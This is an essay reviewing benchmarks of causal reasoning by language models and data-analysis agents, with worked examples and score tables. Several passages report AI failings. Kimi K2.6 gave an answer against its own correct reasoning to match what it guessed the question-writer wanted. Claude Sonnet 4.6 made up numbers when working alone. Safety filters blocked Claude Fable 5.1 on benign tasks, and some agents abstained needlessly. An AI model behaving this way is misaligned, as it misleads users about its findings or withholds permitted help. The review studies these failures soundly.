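According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), analysts justify their assumptions either by appealing to background or expert knowledge or by arguing that an assumption excludes only a negligible share of the possible models. One assumption of the second kind is that a drug does not raise a risk by one route and lower it by exactly the same amount by another. Programs that assume no such exact cancellations can often recover fragments of a causal graph from observational data without an expert. They cannot recover the whole graph, and the assumption does not help with the two lights.

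Experiments can replace a great deal of expert knowledge. If a coin toss alone decides who gets a drug, the causal graph has no other arrows into the drug, so common causes that nobody has thought of cannot bias the result. Someone still has to choose what to test and measure, but the person or program tossing the coin does not need to know how insurance rules usually affect who gets the drug.

The case for requiring general knowledge is strongest where experiments are impossible, because the common cause that ruins a study could then come from any part of life. But a language model could have the wide range of facts this requires without having a wide range of abilities. The range of facts needed also depends on the system. For example, the engineers who built a payment system can write down which component calls which.

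Human experts cannot be sure of their assumptions either. When Mackenzie asked Pearl how anyone can tell whether a causal model is right, he answered, "We never know for sure." Scientists can find evidence against a model, revise it and test the revision, and they reach agreement by argument. In 2023 Pearl thought that no machine could yet revise a theory in this way, and he expected that general AI would eventually surpass scientists by learning to do it. He was forecasting how machines will gain this ability, and none of these theorems shows that a system needs general intelligence to revise theories.

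## Tests with written causal questions

Asking written questions is the easiest way to test whether a language model can reason about causes. A program can generate thousands of questions with their answers, so marking takes almost no effort. One of the most widely used tests of this kind is CLadder, which a team led by Zhijing Jin released in 2023.

### How a question is built

CLadder's generator picks a causal graph, fills in probabilities, chooses one of ten types of question from across Pearl's three levels, and puts the result into ordinary words. The answer is always yes or no. A question in this style might read:

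> Age directly affects whether people take a vitamin and whether they recover. Taking the vitamin also directly affects recovery. Among young people, 60% recover without the vitamin and 75% with it. Among old people, 30% recover without it and 50% with it. 40% of people are old. Does taking the vitamin increase the chance of recovery?

The question is about an intervention, and age is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. Adjusting for it gives:

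- vitamin for everyone: 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%
- vitamin for no one: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%

So the answer is yes. Reaching it requires knowing what a confounder is and which formula adjusts for it, but not working out what affects recovery, because the role of age is given in the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a closed environment because the problem statement contains the graph and all the numbers.

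A short program computed the answer key, so high scores don't indicate general intelligence, and low scores wouldn't show that causal analysis requires it. The scores still matter because a system that takes over an analyst's work has to turn a written description into a causal graph. Part of that step now looks easy, since every model tested on CausalDS, a benchmark that comes with data sets, recovered the graph from a story.

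### Early results

GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly in 2023, where guessing would have given about 50%. A prompt that led it through six steps, starting with writing down the causal graph, raised this to 70%.

It did much worse when it had to work out the graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Corr2Cause. Each question lists the correlations among two to six variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose there are three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden ones. If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, they must both cause C, because any other arrangement of arrows would make A and B correlate. Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but stop correlating once C is known. Three graphs fit these facts: A affects B through C, B affects A through C, or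 C affects both. "A directly causes C" no longer follows, because it is true in only one of these graphs.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on more than 200,000 written causal questions. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its "valid" verdicts that were right with the share of valid claims it found. Random guessing scored 20 out of 100, GPT-4 scored 29, and BART, a small model, did best with 33. Training on the questions raised the best score to 95, but much of that gain depended on how the questions were written. The same model's score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

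*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) took the 2023 scores as proof that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Part of the problem was that the models lacked a procedure, and a suitable one, the PC algorithm, has existed for decades. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, deletes the connections that the independences rule out, and then works out the direction of the remaining arrows where it can. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues split each question into the steps of this algorithm in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), and all five models they tried improved.

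### Remembered facts and invented words

A model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" without any reasoning, because the answer appears many times in its training data. This is the causal parrots objection applied to written tests. One remedy is to contradict common sense, for example with a story in which smoking affects ice cream sales. Another is to invent variables and ask whether "xacx" affects "msad". A third is to generate new questions for every test, so that the answers can't already have been published.

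In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 CLadder questions, using the first two remedies. If the models had been relying on remembered facts, their scores should have fallen sharply. The two smallest models' scores fell, but those of the larger models hardly did. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86% on the ordinary stories and 87% on the versions with invented words. DeepSeek R1, the best model on the ordinary stories, scored 89% and 87%.

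Counterfactual questions were harder, averaging 67% on ordinary stories, compared with 84% for each of the other two levels. Shrestha and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that it had misread the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23, and copied the wrong numbers in 8. When they had GPT-4o write code for DoWhy, the causal inference library, and answer from the output, its average rose from 82% to 91%, and counterfactual questions were no longer much harder than the rest.

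### When the generator gives away the answer

Scores kept rising in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% on nearly 10,000 newly generated CLadder questions. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), who report these results in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that the scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning.

The vitamin question shows why. Its first two probabilities are 60% and 75%. The second is larger and the question is about an increase, so a test-taker who ignored age altogether would correctly answer yes. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities gives the correct answer to nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects, even those that list seven probabilities. Another type of question is worse, because the answer is always "no" to "does X affect Y" and "yes" to "does X not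 affect Y", whatever the graph and the numbers.

To see how well such patterns alone predict answers, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were surface features, such as the question's length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether the word "increase" appeared.

| Percentage correct | All questions | Average effects | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
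|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5 | 99.1 | 93.4 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 48.6 |

A classifier with no causal knowledge outperforms GPT-5.5 on CLadder when GPT-5.5 answers immediately. CLadder has been public since 2023 and is widely copied online, so recent models have probably trained on some of it. Release date is a confounder because newer models are more capable and have also had more chance to learn the dataset's patterns. Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their models had memorized CLadder questions, but a model can learn patterns in how the questions are generated without remembering any single question.

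Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing probabilities needed for the calculation should have left the models guessing, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

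This is strong evidence that the test is flawed, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason. A model that no longer has the numbers can still guess that a harmful-sounding cause does harm, and in stories that follow common sense it will often be right. It should abstain when a question can't be answered, but a yes-or-no format doesn't allow that. The last column of the table also suggests that shortcuts alone don't explain the results. On counterfactuals in which fixed rules determine every outcome, the random forest does no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 gets 94% when it reasons first. GPT-5.5 may have found subtler patterns, but nobody has shown what they are.

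Clarke and colleagues' last piece of evidence is CounterBench, an independently built test of counterfactual questions. Every OpenAI model they tried scored between 48% and 53%, while the random forest scored 79%. They conclude that skill at CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But it is odd that scores stay at chance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, when these models differ so much elsewhere. The prompt demanded a one-word answer, which may be part of the reason. The random forest's score also indicates that CounterBench, like CLadder, has patterns that give away the answers.

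They doubt that repairing CLadder would be enough, because the patterns seem to arise whenever a program generates the questions. They suggest either keeping the generator secret or always reporting a simple classifier's score on the same questions.

### Training on simulated systems

Yes-or-no questions make shortcuts easy. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) instead asks what value every variable in a causal model would take after an intervention, or would have taken had something been different. It has a language model write a small structural causal model as a Python program, then add one variable at a time, up to ten, checking after each step that the program still runs. The variables have meaningless four-letter names. The test-taker gets the complete program, and running it gives the correct answer.

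GPT-5.5 got 45% of these questions right. A model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got 15% before extra training. Astorga and colleagues then trained it on its own correct solutions, moving from systems with two variables to systems with eight, and it reached 39%. Training in that order worked better than using the same number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest systems. A somewhat larger model improved about as much when trained on simulated systems it had written itself as on ones written by GPT-5.

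After narrow training, a small model came close to a leading one on this skill, which is evidence against the idea that the skill depends on general intelligence. The gain carried over only partly to medical vocabulary, which the small model had not trained on. Its score there rose from 18% to 31%, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%. Astorga and colleagues don't claim that the small model has learned causal mechanisms in a way that would hold everywhere.

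GPT-5.5's 45% is less of a problem for automation than it looks, because the task amounts to executing a program by hand, and an agent with access to a computer could simply run it. CauSim doesn't test the harder part, which is building a complete and correct causal model, because the test-taker is given one at the start.

### Designing a study of a real policy

Few written tests go beyond such closed problems. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews tests about particular situations and finds that most draw on Wikipedia, news or common sense, and hardly any on clinical records or legal cases. Models do well at choosing between two causes in a text of a few sentences, but much worse when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths.

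*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to professional work. It uses 744 published studies of real social policies, such as tax reforms and health insurance schemes. A model is given a description of the policy, its aim, where and when it took effect, and what data exist, but no causal graph. It has to choose one of five standard methods, identify the treated and comparison groups, name the variables, and predict the effect.

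| Method | How it estimates the effect | Test cases | GPT-5.1 chose it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Compares the change over time in places with and without the policy | 42 | 57% |
| Instrumental variables | Uses something that shifts who gets the policy but affects the outcome in no other way | 15 | 40% |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares people just above and just below a cutoff for eligibility | 7 | 57% |
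| Synthetic control | Builds a stand-in for the affected place from a weighted mix of others | 7 | 43% |
| Propensity score matching | Pairs treated people with untreated people who were about as likely to be treated | 3 | 33% |

Another language model scores the design out of 45 points by comparing it with the published study. It gives up to 10 points each for the method, the policy variable and the definition of the groups, up to 5 each for the control variables and the outcome, and up to 5 for the reasoning and predicted effect together. The main test uses only the 74 studies published in 2025, to limit what the models could have seen beforehand.

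GPT-5.1 scored highest among the unaided models, at 0.578 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team of seven agents built on GPT-5.1, which tested its design on made-up data and criticized the result, scored 0.665. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The most common mistake was choosing instrumental variables where the published study used difference-in-differences. Models also overlooked matching and sometimes gave plausible but false explanations of how a policy worked.

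The choice of method is the most informative part of the test, and the results on it are poor. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 49% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, the best unaided model, did so in 54%. A program that always chose difference-in-differences would score 57%, because 42 of the 74 studies used that method.

Some of these failures may not be errors. Hernán and colleagues' point about the missing metric applies here because nobody knows the true effect of most policies, so Shi and colleagues can only score agreement with the published analysis. More than one design is often defensible, but an answer that uses a different design from the published one scores zero for method. They classify one example, a study of skilled workers and supply chains in Chinese provinces, as instrumental variables, although its baseline model is a panel regression with fixed effects for province and year.

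GPT-5.1 scored 0.746 on the 670 older studies, which Shi and colleagues attribute to memory. That explanation fits the results for control variables, where the model's score rose from 0.65 to 0.94. It fits the results for the method less well, because the model improved only from 49% to 53%, even though the method is one of the first things a reader of a paper would remember.

InterveneBench tests whether a model can write a sensible plan, but it doesn't give the model the data that could show the plan is unsuitable. For example, difference-in-differences assumes that outcomes in places with and without a policy would have followed parallel trends if the policy had never been introduced. An analyst checks the years before the policy began and abandons the design if the trends were already diverging. On a written test, a model can get full marks for a design that an analyst would reject after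 first looking at the data.

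## Tests of causal analysis on a given data set

An agent that has the data as well as the question can look for such problems itself, so several recent tests supply a data file. The agent writes and runs code to analyze the data, then either reports an effect with its uncertainty or declines to answer. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built one of the most thorough of these tests, *CausalDS*. They invent the whole situation behind each question, so they know the correct answer.

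A program first generates a structural causal model, which the agent never sees. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and an automated check compares the story with the model's graph. The model's equations then generate the data. Often the program also replaces a column with several noisy measurements of the same variable, as a survey might have three rough questions about income instead of a tax record. In those tasks the agent gets the true values for only 4% to 15% of the rows, and has to use them to work out how the measurements relate to the variable.

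Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents each of two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, and its mix of graphs and questions is partly based on published studies and earlier tests. The hard exam has 200 tasks, most of which use badly measured data. The agents had standard statistical software but no internet access.

### Knowing when there is no answer

Seventeen tasks on the realistic exam required the agents to reconstruct the causal graph from the story, and they got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. In three of the six failures, safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from answering.

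GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams, 96.1% on the realistic one and 90.4% on the hard one. Pass rates exclude tasks that call for a numerical estimate and cover only questions with a single correct answer, such as whether an effect is positive, and questions on which the agent should abstain. The realistic exam had 34 such questions and the hard one had 97. With only 34 questions, the 95% interval around Astra's 96.1% runs from 84% to 99%.

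| Percentage correct | Realistic exam: answers | Realistic exam: whether to abstain | Hard exam: answers | Hard exam: whether to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 96 | 78 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 73 | 64 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 52 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 60 | 79 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98 | 48 | 85 | 83 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96 | 46 | 82 | 67 |
| Kimi K3 | 96 | 34 | 86 | 49 |

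The "answers" columns cover answerable questions that the model tried to answer. The "whether to abstain" columns cover questions on which the model should have abstained or abstained needlessly. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 got every answerable question right but abstained on only 60% of the unanswerable ones. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash abstained on about half. In practice, a client who asked such an agent an unanswerable question would often receive a confident but unsupported answer.

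One of the unanswerable tasks is about farmers in a dry region. A subsidy encourages them to irrigate, but irrigation only happens if the soil is permeable enough. Irrigation increases erosion, while permeable soil reduces it. Nobody has measured the soil's permeability. The causal graph therefore has arrows from subsidy to irrigation, from permeability to both irrigation and erosion, and from irrigation to erosion.

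The agent has to list the recorded variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. It can also answer that the effect is identifiable but not by adjustment, or that it is not identifiable at all.

Adjustment fails because the back-door path runs through permeability, which is not in the data. The subsidy, however, is an instrument, since it affects erosion only by changing who irrigates. Suppose the subsidy has only two levels. At the low level no one irrigates, and at the high level farmers irrigate the 60% of fields with permeable soil. Average erosion is 2.0 tons per hectare at the low level and 2.6 at the high level. Because the subsidy is unrelated to the soil, the extra 0.6 tons must come from the irrigated fields. Dividing 0.6 by 60% gives an effect of 1 ton per hectare on those fields.

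Farmers never irrigate the other 40% of fields, so the data contain no information about what irrigation would do there. If it would do nothing, the average effect across all fields is a gain of 0.6 tons per hectare. If it would reduce yields there by 5 tons per hectare, the average effect is a loss of 1.4 tons per hectare. The correct response is that the average effect is not identifiable from the data.

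Seven of the twelve models wrongly answered in all three runs that the effect was identifiable in some other way. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct argument in its reasoning but gave a different answer, guessing that whoever wrote the question expected the simpler one. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which would have made the calculation valid, but the story does not include that information. Across both exams, agents treated an unidentifiable effect as identifiable 796 times, and 502 of those cases had a graph built around an instrument.

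Agents also abstained when they didn't need to. Even when a common cause of two variables is unrecorded, the effect of one on the other can be estimated through an intermediate variable, as tar can be for smoking and cancer. The hard exam has 30 tasks with this structure, and many agents gave up on them after noticing the unrecorded cause. The average pass rate on these tasks was 41%, with GPT-6 Astra at 87% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 27%.

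Neither mistake involves a decision that needs a language model. An identification algorithm can determine from the graph whether the effect is recoverable, and Leban and colleagues used two such programs to produce their answer key. Since the agents almost always reconstructed the graph correctly, an agent that passed its graph to one of these programs should avoid most of these errors. Someone who believes that automating causal analysis requires AGI, and agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has arrived, could attribute GPT-6 Astra's good judgment about abstaining to general intelligence. But the identification programs can make the same decision, and they are clearly not generally intelligent.

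But the algorithm helps only if the graph is right, and these stories make the graph easy to find. The irrigation story states that soil permeability matters and is unobserved. On a real farm, the analyst would have to think of it. Clarke and colleagues' warning about generated questions applies here too. Every CausalDS graph built around an instrument makes the average effect unidentifiable, so a model trained on enough of these exams could learn to abstain whenever a subsidy appears, without using the graph to determine whether the effect is identifiable.

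### Intervals that are too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The agents produced 2,231 usable intervals for causal effects, and 39% of them contained the true value. This share was 79% when the data recorded every variable directly and 29% with the worst measurements. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true value 46% of the time and were the main reason it came fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

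Leban and colleagues describe nearly three quarters of the misses as intervals in the right place but too narrow. A typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. This description makes the agents look better than they were, because the error measure behind it divides by one plus the size of the true effect, so a bad estimate of a small effect can get a low error. In one task the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". By this measure its estimate was off by only 9%, but anyone relying on it would have concluded that the treatment did almost nothing.

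The leading agents had noticed the measurement problem. In nearly all of their failed numerical analyses, they had opened the file with the true values, and they mostly used standard methods to compute the interval. They probably failed because they then treated their reconstruction of the missing variable as exact.

Running the same agent again can also change the answer. In one task with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts. Treated and untreated cases hardly overlapped, so the estimate depended on which formula the agent chose. A good statistician would face the same difficulty but would report an interval wide enough to reflect it.

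### Questions from published studies

Invented data leave out much of what makes real studies difficult, so other researchers take their questions from published work. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions and 139 data sets from three textbooks and 73 papers, mostly in political science. For each question, an agent specifies a study design and then estimates the effect. The benchmark scores the two parts separately to distinguish a model that chooses the right instrument but makes a coding error from one that chooses the wrong design.

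A leading language model named the right broad strategy, such as difference-in-differences, in 81% of cases, but got the full design right in only 38%. Always answering "difference-in-differences" would have named the right strategy in 39% of cases, so the model clearly had some skill at choosing a strategy. The models tested on InterveneBench did no better than always giving the same answer.

Getting the full design right is a demanding standard. In a difference-in-differences study, the agent has to name the strategy, the type of effect, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables, the time variable and the variable that defines the groups. If a model got each of these right 87% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right in 38% of studies. Some errors also matter more than others. A wrong label for the type of effect may be harmless if the calculation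 is sound, but adjusting for something that the treatment affects, such as the severity of illness a week into treatment, can reverse the conclusion.

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) found a similar weakness using more than 300 questions from publications, textbooks and invented scenarios. One question comes from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card about how much schooling raises pay. The agent receives a 1976 survey of young American men, which records their wages, schooling, work experience, race and marital status, whether they lived in the South or in a metropolitan area, and whether their county had a four-year college. The agent is asked, "What is the effect of education on earnings?"

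Regressing wages on schooling would mix the effect of schooling with the effects of ability and family background, which are not in the file. Card used living near a college as an instrument. It makes college cheaper to attend, and Card assumed that it affected wages in no other way. The reference answer is 0.132 on a logarithmic scale, or about 14% more pay for each extra year of schooling. The file does not label the college column as an instrument, so the agent has to recognize that it can serve as one.

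GPT-5-mini's score for choosing the method averaged 54 out of 100 on real studies, compared with 82 on both the textbook examples and the invented data. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to real studies having more variables, messier data and more complex designs. The models they tested usually identified the outcome correctly but chose suitable control variables only about half the time. In *CauSciBench*, models often resorted to methods that measure correlation rather than causation.

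These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between scores on real studies and scores on textbook examples is more informative, because both scores come from the same model. It suggests that success on textbook examples overstates how well a model will do on real research.

A fixed procedure can make up for some of the weakness. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to choose a method, tests the method's assumptions on the data, and switches to another method if they seem wrong. The agent had the best average performance on CauSciBench across model families, although some individual models did better with other prompts.

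### When the published answer may be wrong

As on InterveneBench, an agent that disagrees with a published study has not necessarily made a mistake. Card's estimate has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.228, or 4% to 26% more pay for each year of schooling. Acharya and colleagues count an agent's estimate as accurate only if it is within 5% of the reference value, here between 0.125 and 0.139. An agent that arrived at 0.11 by a defensible method would fail, even though 0.11 is inside Card's interval.

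Card's study has the same structure as the irrigation story. An unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, and an instrument shifts the treatment. Yet the correct response is a number in the test based on Card's study and an abstention in the irrigation test. Both answer keys are defensible because they refer to different quantities. Card's estimate applies to people whose schooling depended on whether there was a college nearby, whereas the irrigation question is about the average across all fields. The education question doesn't specify whose earnings it means. Training on economics papers exposes a model to many examples where an instrument leads to a number, which may be why so many models got the irrigation question wrong.

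Tests built on published studies can hardly measure abstention, because researchers seldom publish questions they could not answer. Leban and colleagues consulted real studies to decide how many unanswerable questions to include, and 99.6% of the effects in those studies were identifiable.

People may not even agree on what a paper found. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had several language models label economics papers by method and direction of effect, then compared the labels on 30 papers with human judgments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 for method and only 0.29 for direction. The sample deliberately included many papers on which the language models disagreed with one another, so agreement is probably better on ordinary papers.

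Simulated data have a known answer but are less realistic than real data. Zhang and colleagues try to get both realism and a known answer by pairing each of 23 real papers with an artificial "twin", a data set with the same causal structure and a reference estimate that they computed. A model reads about the real study and commits to a design before it sees any data. It then writes code to carry out that design on the twin.

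Nine models recovered the reference estimate and its standard error in 15% of cases when they used their own designs, and in 52% when they were given the reference design and instructions on details such as how to compute the standard error. Most of the remaining failures seem to have occurred because the code didn't run. In cases where the code ran under both conditions, the success rate rose from 36% with the models' own designs to 98.5% with the reference design and instructions.

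The failures to run are partly due to the test, which gave each model one attempt, a limit on length and no chance to fix errors. The agents in CausalDS could rerun their code, and only about 5% of their failures were technical breakdowns. Some of the gain from the reference designs may also come from habits that Claude models share, rather than from better designs. Claude models helped build the designs, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Among the other models, success still rose from 9% to 39%. But on the last two pairs, for which Zhang and colleagues finalized all the instructions before running any model, only the Claude models improved.

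Code that runs can also give wrong results. In a separate test on 100 simulated scenarios, 426 analyses ran without an error message, but 15.5% of them either missed the reference estimate by more than half its value or produced no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 50%, the failure rate was 27%. Comparing the results of several models will not always catch such mistakes. In one early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428.

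### When background knowledge misleads

A language model's knowledge of the world helps it draw a causal graph, but can mislead it when the data contradict that knowledge. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models data on an invented drink. The drink was named either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and in the data it either improved or damaged health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, ignoring the name and apparently the data too. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

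The full test, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions with data, five on each of 15 topics such as Simpson's paradox. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the available points when it could write code. The five questions on each topic pose the same problem with different amounts of help. For Simpson's paradox, for example, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest versions and 33% on the hardest.

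This drop is relevant to whether models can notice what needs adjustment without being told, a step that the CausalDS stories make easy. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may avoid many of these traps. But even the hardest version of the Simpson's paradox question is easier than much real work, because the confounder is one of the columns in the file.

### How Netflix divides the work

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a system that Netflix has used for more than 100 analyses a month since June 2026. A data scientist first writes a plan that states the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. The agent then runs a prepared notebook of standard statistical methods and checks whether the treated and untreated people are similar enough to compare. A second agent reviews the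 results and points out weaknesses, and the data scientist decides whether to trust the results.

Chou and colleagues tested the system on 231 simulated data sets from a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. It was about as accurate as the competition's 44 methods, many of which experts had tuned by hand. Its 95% intervals for the effect on treated people contained the true value about 95% of the time. The agents in CausalDS did far worse, partly because their data were much noisier. But the result also suggests that a prepared statistical routine can produce reliable intervals without a very capable model.

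In a further comparison on ten of these data sets, the routine mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up numbers unrelated to the true effects when it was given only the plan, a small sample and the location of the full file. Inside oci-agent, the same model recovered the true effect in nine of the ten data sets and did better than when it wrote its own analysis code.

Real data can also have a known answer if someone has run an experiment. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration assigned job training at random, and the training raised participants' average earnings in 1978 by $1,794. The economist Robert LaLonde later used this experiment to check whether analysts could have found the effect without the randomized control group. When people from either of two national surveys replace that group, a simple comparison makes it look as if training lowered earnings,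 by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other, because the people surveyed were much better off to begin with.

Because the $1,794 figure is famous, a model could reproduce it from its training data. Chou and colleagues therefore renamed the columns, resampled the data and shifted the trainees' earnings by various amounts. The model's estimates moved with the shifts, so it was not repeating the published figure. The full system had a median error of 19% with one survey and 52% with the other, and the model did much worse when it wrote its own analysis. For the harder survey, the critic did not certify the result in 19 of 20 runs, because so few people surveyed resembled the trainees. This was a sensible abstention on real data, and it required only a standard check, with no causal graph.

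Software can now do much of the middle of an analysis. It can turn a complete description into a graph, decide whether the effect is identifiable, estimate it, and reject comparisons that fail standard checks. None of this seems to require AGI, because single-purpose programs do most of it. Agents are less dependable at choosing controls in a messy real study and at judging uncertainty when the measurements are poor. The evidence on controls comes from older models, but GPT-6 Astra still had trouble with uncertainty. None of these tests shows whether an agent can think of an important confounder that is missing from both the description and the data. At Netflix, people choose the confounders, frame the question, and judge whether an effect is large enough to matter.

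A Netflix analysis shows why such choices are hard to automate. The company wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone from the data scientists' plan, ran a reasonable regression and wrote a polished report. The same model inside oci-agent produced an estimate a quarter as large. The lower estimate is plausible because early users of anything new tend to be unusually keen customers, but no experiment exists to confirm it. The two estimates also cover different groups of members, because oci-agent dropped those who were very unlikely to try the new entertainment. The right group to study depends on how the company plans to use the answer.

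## Tests in which the system chooses its own experiments

An experiment could have shown which of Netflix's two estimates was closer to the truth. Running one requires deciding what to change, by how much and for whom. Tests that supply a data file can't measure how well an agent would make those decisions, because someone else has already made them.

Choosing experiments is a separate skill from interpreting results. A doctor can read every blood test correctly and still order the wrong ones. The choice matters most when experiments are scarce. If a factory has 25 settings, turning each one up and then down takes 50 experiments, and any of the 300 pairs of settings might work only in combination. Anyone limited to 15 experiments has to rule out most of these possibilities without testing them.

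In 2026, several research groups built simulated worlds to test how well a system chooses its own experiments. CausaLab released a causal discovery benchmark called Reactor Lab. Two others, ACED and CausalGame, record every experiment an agent runs, so researchers can see where an investigation went wrong.

### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives agents simulated production systems whose output has dropped. In the ACED-REPAIR part of the test, agents have to find the cause and recommend a fix.

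One of these systems is a greenhouse with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Irrigation runs at about 12 pulses of water a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting stops the plants from taking up micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't observe the micronutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a marker of it.

The greenhouse also contains false leads. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because the planting date, which the agent can't see, affects all three. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield if the dose is too high. The simulator assigns these roles to realistic names at random, so irrigation might have no effect in another greenhouse, and knowing about gardening doesn't help.

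The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, or run Python code on the data so far. It has 15 experiments. At the end it recommends a fix, and the simulator applies that fix to the hidden model. If U is the average true output, the score is

B(fix) = [U(fix) − U(no change)] / [U(best fix) − U(no change)].

Chen and colleagues count a fix as working if B is at least 0.9. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter, so a working fix must raise it to roughly 1,005. The agent must also explain the fault by naming the marker, the misleading correlates, and the direction in which each effective control works. A world counts as "accepted" only if the fix works and the explanation is mostly right.

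On 54 worlds, with three runs each, the acceptance rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were below 4%. These figures are rough, since GPT-6.1 Sol's rates in its three runs on the same worlds were 43%, 22% and 31%.

### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every setting an agent tried, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which an agent reached each stage in its first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause of the fault.

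| | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

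The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered and moved it the right way. Their failures usually came afterwards, when they missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, in choosing what to test. Agents rarely failed by misreading the results, since those that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

Results varied widely with the kind of fault. The next table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right. Figures for the GPT-6 models are averages over three runs on the 54 worlds, and those for Opus come from one run on all 540.

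| What the correct fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Ignoring a control that changes only the reported output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Finding a dose between too little and too much | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Acting on a setting upstream of a misleading correlate | 61% | 61% | 53% |
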